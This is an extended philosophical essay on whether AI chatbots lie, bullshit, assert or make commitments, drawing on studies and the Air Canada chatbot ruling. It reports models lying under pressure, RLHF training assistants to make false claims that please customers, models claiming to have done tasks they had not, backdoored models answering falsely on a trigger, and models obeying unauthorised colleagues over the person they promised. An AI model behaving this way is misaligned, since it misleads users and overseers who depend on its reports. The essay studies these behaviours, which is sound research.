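Ren and colleagues tried to rule out a change of belief by avoiding prompts that claim new evidence. But Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation about chakras could reverse what Gemma represented as factual without giving it any evidence. People can also talk themselves into believing things, as John Dean did when he came to believe he had given Nixon a warning he only wished he had given. If a model's beliefs changed this way under pressure, its false statement would be a mistake like Anna's.

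After each answer GPT-4o gave under pressure, the researchers asked it whether what it had said was true, using a question meant to bring it out of its role. Its replies agreed with the MASK labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the pressure usually hadn't changed its beliefs for long. It doesn't show that the model was considering the truth while it wrote the falsehood, because it could have worked out the answer afresh when asked. Nor does the check distinguish lying from playing a role, since an actor could also answer truthfully after leaving the stage.

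Better evidence comes from inside a model. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told a small Llama model to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The model's intermediate layers were already producing candidate lies, such as Sydney and Melbourne, at the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. When the researchers disabled parts of the network at those tokens, the model often told the truth. They didn't find the same pattern when the model answered honestly.

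Lying also depended on a small part of the model. Its attention mechanism has 1,024 units called heads. On questions the model normally answered reliably, switching off 12 heads reduced its false answers to about its ordinary error rate. In another example, the model was told to make something up and described Jeff Bezos as a professional cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon, despite the same instruction.

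So the model still had the truth available when it said something false, and the process that produced the falsehood differed from the one that produces mistakes. That is evidence against a change of belief, at least in these cases. However, someone who says "Tell a lie" and then hears one hasn't been deceived, so by the usual definition neither the model nor a person who obeyed the same instruction would be lying.

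Whether a role excuses a false statement depends on whether the audience knows about the role. An actor who confesses to murder on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows he is acting. But a press officer who reads out a statement he disbelieves is lying to reporters who don't know he disbelieves it, even if his employer wrote every word. MASK includes both kinds of case. In some examples, the model drafts misinformation at the user's request, so it resembles a ghostwriter whose client will do the lying. In others, the model privately receives the facts and is encouraged to give the user a false account. The user doesn't know that the model is playing a part, so if the model believes the facts it received, the role is no excuse.

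Ren and colleagues didn't test whether a model intended to mislead anyone, and say that the intent is "built into the fabric of the examples". It would be fairer to call their result a rate of contradiction under pressure. For many practical purposes that rate is what matters, since a customer who buys the wrong product has the same problem whether or not the model intended to mislead them.

### Indifferent by construction

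Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that models can't lie, because a liar must have some concern with the truth. They also reject the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a model is trying to represent the world and misperceives it. In their view, developers design models to produce text that looks like human writing, not to represent the world, so everything a model produces is bullshit, even when it is true.

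"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes hard bullshit from soft. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, which Frankfurt calls the speaker's "enterprise". Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. The paper argues that models produce at least the soft kind, and perhaps the hard kind too, if the way people designed a model can give it intentions. It also argues that the choice of word matters because it affects what policymakers and the public expect of the technology.

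If they are right, the difference between people and models is one of kind. Frankfurt's politician is indifferent to the truth about the town, but he presumably cares about the truth on other matters, such as whether his car has fuel. A model would be indifferent to the truth of everything it says.

The argument is an inference from what developers train a model to do to how the model does it. In reply to a similar argument about belief, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a network might get better at predicting text by keeping track of what is true. The same reply applies here. The training goal is also described incompletely, because later training often rewards answers that pass an automatic check. In mathematics, for example, a false answer fails the check however human it sounds.

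Fisher objects, on different grounds, that if models really have no minds, it isn't clear that they can be indifferent to truth, or even that they say anything. The wind can make a noise like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and it isn't bullshitting. She therefore replaces Frankfurt's definition with one that doesn't require mental states. Under her definition, a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether its answer is true.

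By that definition, whether a model bullshits depends on how it works. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It produced a story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major emerged soaked but smiling. She knew of no such incident. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of one. Other users still got the false story, so she doesn't claim that OpenAI had fixed the problem. But the second answer shows what a model that checks its claims might do.

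Such a check could happen before the answer reaches the user, or the system could look the matter up and report what it finds. To avoid bullshitting, it doesn't need a true answer or even a good source. A person who trusts a bad newspaper isn't a bullshitter, because they take some account of whether the claim is true. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to, and that some will do it more than others, as some people do.

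On her account, the difference is one of degree, or at most a superficial difference of kind. But the account leaves open what counts as assessing a claim. She was thinking mainly of checking outside sources, and a model may do some assessing internally. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that separates Michael Jordan from Michael Batkin checks whether a name is familiar. That is less than checking whether a sentence is true, but more than Carla did before she answered.

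### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed in 2025 to stop asking about the speaker and look only at the output. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk, summarises their three reasons:

- Models that developers have trained for correctness do seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent, yet they still sometimes produce bullshit.
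- A human bullshitter is capable of caring about the truth, and it is doubtful that a model is, so comparing the two treats the model as too human.
- If everything a model produces is bullshit, the word no longer separates bad answers from good ones.

Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a philosophical topic, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but on the view of Hicks and colleagues, both answers are bullshit. Wyatt instead defines an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

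This is a sensible way to sort answers, but it no longer has anything to do with sincerity. The stranger wants to catch the last train. Anna's honest mistake counts as bullshit because it doesn't help him, while Ben's attempted lie doesn't count as bullshit because it gives him the right time. An account based only on outputs measures how useful they are, but the three answers at the station were worth comparing because usefulness differs from sincerity.

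Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks that neither Fisher nor Gunkel and Coghlan fully meet the original argument on its own terms. Drawing on philosophical accounts of artefact function, he argues that the claim that ChatGPT is a bullshitter has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Function is the right thing to examine, because "designed to produce convincing text" is a claim about function, and things can acquire functions that their first designers didn't give them. He also argues that calling ChatGPT a bullshitter does harm in universities by getting in the way of teaching students to use such tools sensibly. If it does, that is a good reason to choose another word, but it doesn't show that the word is wrong.

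Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit", even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's errors. That would rule out both Hinton's preferred word, "confabulate", and Frankfurt's "bullshit". But researchers can still ask, without any of these words, whether a model's claims depend on what it internally treats as true, and they can measure the answer.

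### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured that dependence. For each statement they record two numbers. The first, p, is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when asked in a multiple-choice format. The second, y, is what the model actually claims in conversation, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". They then calculate the correlation r between the two:

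r = (m₁ − m₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average of p over the statements the model claimed were true, m₀ is the average over those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|.

Suppose a saleswoman is asked whether each of 100 cameras is waterproof. She privately gives half of them a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. If she says yes to the likely ones and no to the rest, she is sincere, so r is 1 and the index is 0. If she says the opposite each time, she is lying and r is −1, but the index is still 0 because her claims depend entirely on her beliefs. If she answers by tossing a coin, r will be close to 0 and the index close to 1. This closely matches Frankfurt's scheme, with the honest speaker and the liar together at one end and the bullshitter at the other.

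Real liars are rarely so consistent. If the saleswoman says yes to all the likely cameras and half of the unlikely ones, r is 0.58 and the index is 0.42. She may have been careless about the unlikely cameras, or she may have lied about the ones she most wanted to sell. The index is the same in both cases. If she says yes to every camera, the index is undefined, because her claims don't vary and so can't be correlated with anything.

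Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In their experiments, a model acted as a shopping assistant and the customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The customer could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, then counted how often it claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for a small Llama 3 model:

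| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's multiple-choice answers still reflected what it knew, so it apparently hadn't become confused, but it had stopped basing its claims on that knowledge. The second row looks like bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because the assistant had nothing to go on. The third looks more like lying, because the assistant's errors were nearly always ones that would please customers. An indifferent assistant would have made false denials as readily as false promises.

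The training also made paltering more common and nearly doubled its harm to the quality of customers' choices, making it the most damaging of the four types of bullshit in the study. These results are less certain than the ones in the table because an AI judge identified the types, and people who did the same task hardly agreed with one another about what counted.

These are small, old models, and the training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could find out what they had bought. But the experiment is evidence against the claim that models are indifferent to truth by construction. The same network's claims followed its information fairly closely before this training and only loosely after it, although it generated text in the same way. Training weakened this connection, so different training can presumably strengthen it.

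DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, is more pessimistic about RLHF. He argues that people prefer fluent, complete and confident answers, so a system trained on their preferences learns to sound as if it knows. In one of his examples, a model tells a user that a parcel should arrive in three to five business days, though it has no access to delivery records. In such training, he writes, "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing pushes the model towards it.

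That is too strong, because raters do mark down falsehoods they notice. The pressure towards truth disappears where raters can't check, as in the shopping experiment, and that is also where users most depend on the model. DeVilling is more convincing when he separates calibration from honest speech. He imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If the model states every answer flatly, it still misleads its users by presenting as certain what it holds to be only probable, as Carla did.

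### Honesty by training

Developers can also train for honesty directly. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. It sets a higher standard of honesty than many people think they need to meet. It rules out even the white lies people often tell, such as saying they love a present they dislike. It also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing, so it covers paltering too.

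The standard applies to sincere assertions. Claude may write a persuasive essay, brainstorm or play a character when the user asks, and it may decline to share information. Kant made much the same distinction. Anthropic says that honesty is close to an absolute requirement, though the document doesn't list dishonesty among its absolute prohibitions.

A model that met this standard would tell fewer lies than the people in DePaulo's diary study. But the document states aims, and only tests of the resulting models can show how far they meet them. If a model did meet the standard, would it be sincere, or would it only have learned to produce the sentences a sincere speaker would?

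Training a model to be honest doesn't settle whether it is sincere. Parents use praise and punishment to teach children not to lie, and nobody thinks an honest adult is insincere because of it. The model's sincerity depends on what the training produced. Raters can't see what a model believes, so they can only reward answers that look honest to them. A model could get the highest reward by saying whatever the raters think is true. Its answers would differ from a sincere model's only when the raters were wrong or couldn't check.

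Economists solved the same problem by having people roll a die in private and report the number, which tests whether they want to be honest or only to look honest. The equivalent for a model is a question on which its belief and the approved answer differ. Slocum and colleagues came close to this test with models they trained to believe that an oven should be set hotter than usual. One model kept to its implanted temperature, although nearly any rater would have marked the usual one correct. That looks like sincere reporting of a false belief, although the researchers were testing belief and didn't reward or punish the answer.

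There is also some evidence that honesty in models is more than honest-sounding phrases. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash in it, and some dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. The models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes also tended to lie less on MASK. On the other hand, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one old Llama model by 12.2 percentage points, and a person whose honesty depended that much on a reminder would not strike us as deeply committed to it.

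People often give something up to be honest, which is partly why we admire honesty. The people who reported a low roll gave up money. A model has no money to lose, and nobody knows whether it loses anything else by telling the truth. The nearest equivalent is a conflict between the truth and what the model's instructions favour. Models differ by degree in how truthful they are in such conflicts, as people do. Kant would also have required speakers to be aware of what they believe as they declare it. In the experiments with planted thoughts, some models showed a limited version of this awareness, but the experiments didn't test it on beliefs.

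## Commitment: answering for what one says

At 22:15 a stranger asks Anna when the last train goes, and she tells him that it left at 22:10. She believes this, but the last train leaves at 22:40, so he pays for a taxi he didn't need. When he finds out, he can complain that she misinformed him. He couldn't make that complaint against a stopped clock, even if it had misled him just as badly. Many philosophers think that being open to such complaints is part of what makes her words an assertion. If so, a model could be accurate, and perhaps even sincere, and its words could still lack part of what makes hers an assertion.

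### What an assertion commits the speaker to

Shapiro's *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* distinguishes two versions of this view. The older comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting to swearing an affidavit before a magistrate. Whoever swears one accepts in advance that he will suffer if his statement isn't true. Everyday assertions carry no fixed penalty, but Peirce thought that a speaker who turns out to be wrong still loses some of his reputation for truthfulness, unless he has a good excuse.

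Robert Brandom, who denied that a parrot trained to say "That's red" reports anything, developed the other version. He treats assertion as part of a practice of giving and asking for reasons. An assertion entitles other people to rely on the claim and repeat it, and it commits the speaker to justify the claim or withdraw it if someone challenges it. The commitment supports the entitlement, because a person who repeats the claim can refer a challenger to the original speaker.

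A speaker can be liable for a falsehood without owing reasons for what he said. In one of Shapiro's examples, someone who has done some detective work declares that he will eat his hat if Smith isn't guilty. He stands to lose if Smith is innocent. But if asked for his evidence, he can apparently reply "Just wait and you'll see" without breaking any rule.

Marsili's *The definition of assertion* therefore includes both parts of commitment. A speaker who asserts something is accountable, meaning others may blame or otherwise penalise the speaker if the claim is false. The speaker also has a discursive responsibility to show that the claim is true if someone legitimately questions it. Marsili adds that an assertion must explicitly present the claim as true.

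He uses guesses to illustrate the second part. If someone says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara", a listener may ask what makes them think so, but it would be odd to ask whether they really know it, and they can simply answer that they don't. Someone who says flatly that Luca kissed Mara can't dismiss the question so easily. If Carla, who guessed the time of the train, had said "At a guess, 22:40", she would have committed herself to very little. By leaving out "at a guess", she took on a duty to defend a time for which she had no evidence.

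A speaker takes on this kind of commitment even if he is insincere, just as a borrower owes a debt even if he doesn't mean to repay it. Ben, who wanted to strand the stranger, is as committed to his answer as Anna is to hers, although only Anna believed what she said.

### The same mistake by a person and by a chatbot

Suppose the stranger had asked Anna whether she was sure. She would have owed him an answer, and she could have said she read the time on the poster by the entrance. That would have met the challenge for the moment and told him where to look. A week later he tells her that the poster was a year old. Anna can't defend her claim, so she takes it back and apologises. From then on she no longer has to defend 22:10, and nobody can cite her as a reason for believing it. The stranger may still resent paying for the taxi, and next time he will check what she tells him. Anna doesn't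 enjoy that, so she starts checking her claims too.

Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer. If the stranger asks whether it is sure, it may name a timetable as its source. But as with Claude's story about carrying the 1, the reason it gives may have played no part in producing the answer. If he says the timetable is out of date, it will probably apologise. Its apology is weaker evidence of a mistake than Anna's, because models sometimes also give up correct answers to please a user who claims to be an expert.

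When the next traveller opens a new conversation, the model has the same weights and may well output 22:10 again. The chatbot's retraction ends with the conversation unless the product saves it, while Anna's still holds the following week. If the stranger stops trusting the chatbot, the company that runs it may lose a customer, but the model gets no information about this.

The two conversations could therefore match word for word, including the apology, so an argument about whether the chatbot really asserted anything has to rely on their context.

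### Whether the penalty has to hurt

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. One is that the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that part of their job is to describe how things are. A network trained only to predict text fails this requirement, because its job is to continue the text whether or not the result is true. A model trained further for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may meet it.

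The other requirement is that the people a speaker deals with can sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn include this because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms, and they think that even the models with further training don't meet it. In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they divide sanctioning into three parts: listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can rate a chatbot's answers, and engineers can train it on the ratings, so a chatbot could have something like the first two. They argue that it lacks the third because it has no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for it.

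Someone who writes an anonymous letter accusing a neighbour of theft has surely made an assertion, even if nobody finds out who wrote it. Marsili's definition allows for this, because being accountable requires only that others would be entitled to blame the writer. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the writer still has interests that a penalty would damage.

Companies are a harder case. A railway can lose passengers and pay fines, but it doesn't feel anything. If a fine is still bad for the railway, then having interests doesn't require feelings, and Butlin and Viebahn would have to explain why an AI system couldn't have such interests. If the fine is bad only for the railway's owners and staff, then the railway fails the third condition too, and only those people can assert anything.

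### Speakers who are still learning

A three-year-old who says that the cat is in the garden may well be informing her parents, but they don't hold her to it as they would hold Anna. They correct her and expect a little more from her each year. Williams and Bayne, whom Löhr cites, considered how children come to assert things and proposed a category of "proto-assertion" that also includes chatbots' statements. The category accommodates both the similarity between those statements and ours and the objections to calling them assertions.

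By Adler's test, if an intermediate case is possible, the difference is probably one of degree. But the child is developing toward full responsibility, because the adults' corrections shape the same person who will speak tomorrow and the adults treat her as someone who will eventually answer for herself. A chatbot may speak far better than she does without developing toward responsibility at all. If so, it shares the child's lack of responsibility but not the development that makes her case intermediate.

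In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models can't make assertions because they lack what he calls discursive respect for the listener. Cooperative speakers show this respect by considering what the listener is trying to find out and adjusting what they say accordingly. In his technical sense, making an assertion means using an ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, so something that can't cooperate can't assert. Liars can still make assertions, because they have that ability and misuse it.

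Almotahari argues that chatbots lack discursive respect by considering what we owe them. When two people cooperate in a conversation and one respects the other, that respect must be returned, because it would be unfair to take the benefit without giving anything back. If the stranger walked away while Anna was mid-sentence, he would owe her an explanation, but if he closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering, he owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no respect for him, since he would otherwise have owed it respect in return.

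Another explanation fits the closed tab just as well. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because they can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect causes. But a system that can't suffer this harm might still take careful account of what a user wants to know. He would answer that this attitude isn't respect, because respect within a joint activity creates a claim to respect in return. His conclusion then depends heavily on how he defines respect, and less on anything we have learned about chatbots.

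Almotahari's definition also excludes very young children. He says that an adult who talks with a very young child acts as a caretaker and does most of the work of communicating, so the child passes on knowledge in a different way and asserts only in the everyday sense of the word. This is consistent, but it means that his definition no longer separates all people from machines.

Almotahari also discusses Freiman and Miller's question of why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one, since passengers learn the same thing from both. He thinks that passengers may learn from the computer as they would from a reliable clock, or as monkeys learn from one another's calls. But passengers who miss a flight because of a wrong announcement complain to the airport whether an employee or a computer made it, while there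 is no organisation behind a monkey's call to take a complaint.

### Speaking for a company

When a press officer announces that a railway will run late trains on New Year's Eve, the railway, not the press officer, is making the promise, because it has authorised her to speak for it and the public knows that. She still has a responsibility of her own, because she could refuse to read out a statement she knows is false. So both the organisation and its spokesperson can usually answer for an announcement.

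Several philosophers treat chatbots as proxies in this way. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion and assigns the responsibility to people or companies, or else to nobody. Löhr also quotes Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who hold that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. On this view, a chatbot, unlike the press officer, has no responsibility of its own, but a person or a company still answers for what it says.

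A Canadian dispute tested the idea. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for reduced bereavement fares retroactively. Air Canada employees later said customers couldn't. The law firm Lerners adds that the chatbot gave a deadline of 90 days from the date of the ticket, and that its answer linked to a page on the site that contradicted it. Moffatt hadn't read that page.

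Moffatt claimed $880 from Air Canada. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*, the tribunal described the airline as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected this. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Business Law Today notes that, in the tribunal's view, customers needn't check one part of a website against another. It also notes that the tribunal isn't a court.

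So the airline had to answer for the chatbot's statement because it had been careless, not simply because the statement was false. Peirce's magistrate would have been stricter in one way, since a false affidavit gets its author into trouble unless he has an excuse. The result still resembles ordinary accountability quite closely. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's words and complained about them, and the airline had to make up the loss.

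Löhr thinks that proxies can't explain everything a chatbot says. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology, because Alexa was only passing on the order. But if Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, because Alexa learns by making mistakes and Amazon couldn't predict or control this one. Yet assertions create obligations to particular listeners, so somebody should owe the owner an excuse. Nobody does, and Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

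Löhr sees only two ways out. We can broaden our idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or we can say that chatbots don't speak at all, which would leave us without words for what they do. But we already talk with small children who can't fully answer for what they say, and we don't find those conversations mysterious. If a four-year-old tells a visitor that the sun is shining, the visitor can look out of the window to check. If the child is rude, a parent may apologise, and Löhr himself compares a company's responsibility for its chatbot to a parent's for a child.

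His claim that the company lacks control is also too strong. A developer can't predict each false sentence, but it can measure how often its product states falsehoods and decide whether to sell it anyway. In many products the weights don't change as the owner talks, so a wrong answer isn't always a stage in learning. The Air Canada ruling also supports holding the company responsible, because it held the airline liable for chatbot statements the airline hadn't chosen.

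The gap is more convincing for a general assistant that doesn't speak for anyone in particular. Suppose the stranger asks such an assistant about the last train. The railway never authorised it to answer, and its developer has no view about trains at a country station. The press officer passes on what her employer has decided to say, but nobody decided what the assistant should say about the train. The developer might owe the stranger a product made with reasonable care, but it's hard to find anyone who vouched for the answer of 22:10.

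Journalists and experts answer for their claims afterwards, through corrections, legal liability and loss of reputation. When a machine's verdict reaches the public, it may be unclear who answers for it. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) therefore proposes that, where the stakes are high, a system should have to justify its verdict when it gives it. Under this proposal, the system would answer yes or no only if it could present grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would return "Undetermined".

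In Jülich's example, a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption, and the answer depends partly on a threshold of $500,000 for what counts as serious. The system can show how it applied that threshold, but the institution that chose the threshold has to defend it. Jülich concludes that such a certificate supplies grounds but not responsibility. A link to a source wouldn't be enough for him, and the Air Canada case shows why, since the chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer.

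### Promises that nobody can keep

Promises are a useful test because they commit a speaker to do something later, and researchers can check whether the speaker could do it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, point out that a chatbot which says "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the product could carry it out. Anyone who knows how the product is set up can recognise an empty promise as soon as the chatbot makes it, whereas a broken promise shows up only later. The chatbot may lack the means, as when it promises an email without access to email, it may not be running at the right time, or it may promise a call from a colleague it has no way to reach.

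Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four fairly small open models failed in 45.9% of their responses when they had no tools and no information about their situation. In 37.2% they made an empty promise, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate was only 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly because it explained that it couldn't help and suggested another way.

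These figures depend on the requests and on the automatic checker. People wrote more than half of the requests from templates, and the small models failed much less often on requests that came from real commands to voice assistants (26.2% of responses). The checker also sometimes mistook an honest refusal for an empty promise, and correcting for that alone would lower the main figure to about 31.5%. The checker, GPT-6.1 Sol, also graded its own answers. The study didn't include people.

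Many of the failures occurred because the models lacked information about their own circumstances. When the researchers told the small models that they ran only when a user wrote to them, the failure rate fell to 25.0%. When they supplied a scheduling tool instead, it fell to 14.8%. A person who promises to phone tomorrow rarely needs to be told that she will still exist then. Without a scheduler, the chatbot lacks a component it needs to keep its promise, so the difference is radical in the modest sense, and engineers can remove it.

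When the small models had a scheduler, telling them about their situation made no difference to how often they failed. Three of the four sometimes promised a reminder without setting one, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same more rarely. These models had the means to keep their promises but didn't always use them, which is also true of many people who keep diaries.

### Who can let a model off its promise

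A promise belongs to the person who received it. If an assistant promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final, Alice can cancel the booking, but a colleague in the same chat can't. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether six models track who can cancel a promise. They wrote 1,440 scripted episodes in which an assistant makes a promise in a shared company chat and someone later tries to cancel it. The one trying to cancel could be Alice, a person she had named to decide for her, an ordinary colleague, her manager or a bot.

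The models made two opposite errors, carrying out promises that Alice had cancelled and dropping promises that she had not. After she cancelled directly, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway when the agenda was ready a few messages later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never made that mistake, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague without authority told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%, usually without asking Alice. If Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two-thirds of runs.

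A person who had just joined the company might also obey a confident colleague, and the study gives no figure for how often. But the models' behaviour is relevant to Löhr's point that speakers owe their promises and assertions to particular people. A model that follows whoever spoke last produces the words of a promise without treating it as owed to Alice.

Both errors became less common when the models had help. One paragraph explaining who may cancel a request raised GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of fully correct handling from 50% to 81%. The smaller models also needed to know whether a promise was still in force. When Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep a written record of their promises, four stopped carrying out cancelled ones. GPT-6-luna, another OpenAI model, handled 49% of the episodes correctly with the paragraph alone and 83% with the record as well. The improvement is gradual and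 comes from ordinary means, and a human assistant can improve in much the same way by learning to use a diary.

### Being ready to defend an answer

Some researchers measure commitment by asking the model about it. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models report two things along with each answer. The first, b, is how likely the answer is to be correct. The second, c, is how firmly the model could defend it if someone challenged it. Both use a ten-step scale that runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the belief-commitment gap is

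Γ = c − b

An honest and moderately careful speaker should have a gap near zero. Ben could have a large positive gap, because he could insist on a time he believed was wrong.

When the researchers told one open model, Qwen3-32B, to give false answers that sounded honest, its deceptive answers had an average c of 0.438 and b of 0.073, a gap of about 0.36. When they also told it to sound as certain as possible and report the highest confidence it could justify, c rose to 0.850 while b fell slightly to 0.054. The gap also appeared in tests that put two models under pressure without asking for falsehoods. In those tests, the average gap was positive for the answers that an automatic monitor judged deceptive and negative for the rest.

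Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the scores, and asked which one they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of the pairs, people chose the answer with the higher c. They may have been responding to something else, such as better arguments. Either way, a model's low rating of an answer doesn't protect its users unless someone asks for that rating.

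The measure misses some false answers. Researchers had trained some models to answer falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models, more like Anna than Ben, rated their false answers about 85% likely to be true on average, so the gap didn't reveal the falsehoods.

Asad and colleagues take the word "commitment" partly from Marsili's work, but c measures something different. They ask the model how coherent and persuasive a defence of its answer it could give, regardless of whether the answer is true. A barrister could give a high score to the defence of a client she believes is guilty. The researchers warn that a self-report doesn't show whether the model would stand by its answer when challenged.

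Even a model that stood by its answer would have shown only stubbornness or skill in argument. Anna is committed to 22:10 because she asserted it, and she would be just as committed if she were too shy to defend it. She can't increase or cancel her commitment by deciding how firmly she feels about it, whereas one extra instruction nearly doubled the score for Qwen's false answers. Responsibility also includes taking a claim back when the defence fails. A speaker who argues hard for a claim he thinks is probably false fails in that responsibility, and the gap is largest for such speakers.

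### Memory, reputation and penalties

A railway could give its station chatbot a permanent record of every train time it has announced, publish how often it was wrong, retrain it on its errors and set aside money to refund taxi fares to people it has misled. The chatbot would then have several things that Anna has and an ordinary chatbot lacks.

The record would make retractions last. If the chatbot found out that it had given the stranger the wrong time, it could correct itself for the next traveller, and it might even send the stranger a message. The experiment with written promises suggests that this would work better the more reliably the model consulted its record. That reliability is a matter of degree, and people vary in it too.

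Travellers could use a published error rate to judge how far to trust the chatbot, but a reputation also has to belong to someone or something. The railway might replace the model next month and keep the name, and the new model would then inherit a reputation it hadn't earned. Companies face a similar problem when their staff change. The public deals with it by attaching the reputation to the company, which remains the same company and can be expected to protect its name. People could also attach a reputation to a chatbot's name, although the railway, rather than the chatbot, would be protecting it.

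Penalties are the hardest part of commitment to supply for an AI. They can affect what a model says, since models that expected to lose points for mistakes declined to answer more often. Marsili observes that people avoid false claims to protect their reputations. Retraining could similarly discourage a chatbot from making false claims, without hurting it. Butlin and Viebahn would presumably say that retraining still isn't a sanction, because nothing bad happens to the model.

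Which of these matters depends on what penalties are for. If their only purpose is to keep statements reliable, a model that becomes more careful under penalties has the relevant property to some degree. But the stranger may also want Anna to recognise that she let him down, and he may then forgive her. If all he can do about the chatbot is have someone adjust it, that is more like having a clock repaired. Greater accuracy would give him fewer reasons to complain, but no amount of it would change what he can do when the chatbot is wrong.

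Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that AI truthfulness differs from human truthfulness in kind. Following Brandom, he treats commitment as a position in a practice where speakers assess one another, can be sanctioned, and bear the consequences when others stop accepting what they say. In his view, chatbots lack the position that people hold in this practice. He argues that no test of a model's abilities could show that it had acquired one, just as better handwriting doesn't make someone a notary. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

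The law already does something similar for companies, which can owe money and lose lawsuits without having minds. If it did the same for chatbots, a change in the rules would remove a difference in kind, at least in law. That could leave people worse off. If the Canadian tribunal had treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and the only one responsible, Moffatt would have had a claim against something that didn't have $650.88. The station chatbot's deposit avoids this problem, but the money belongs to the railway, so the railway still answers for the wrong time.
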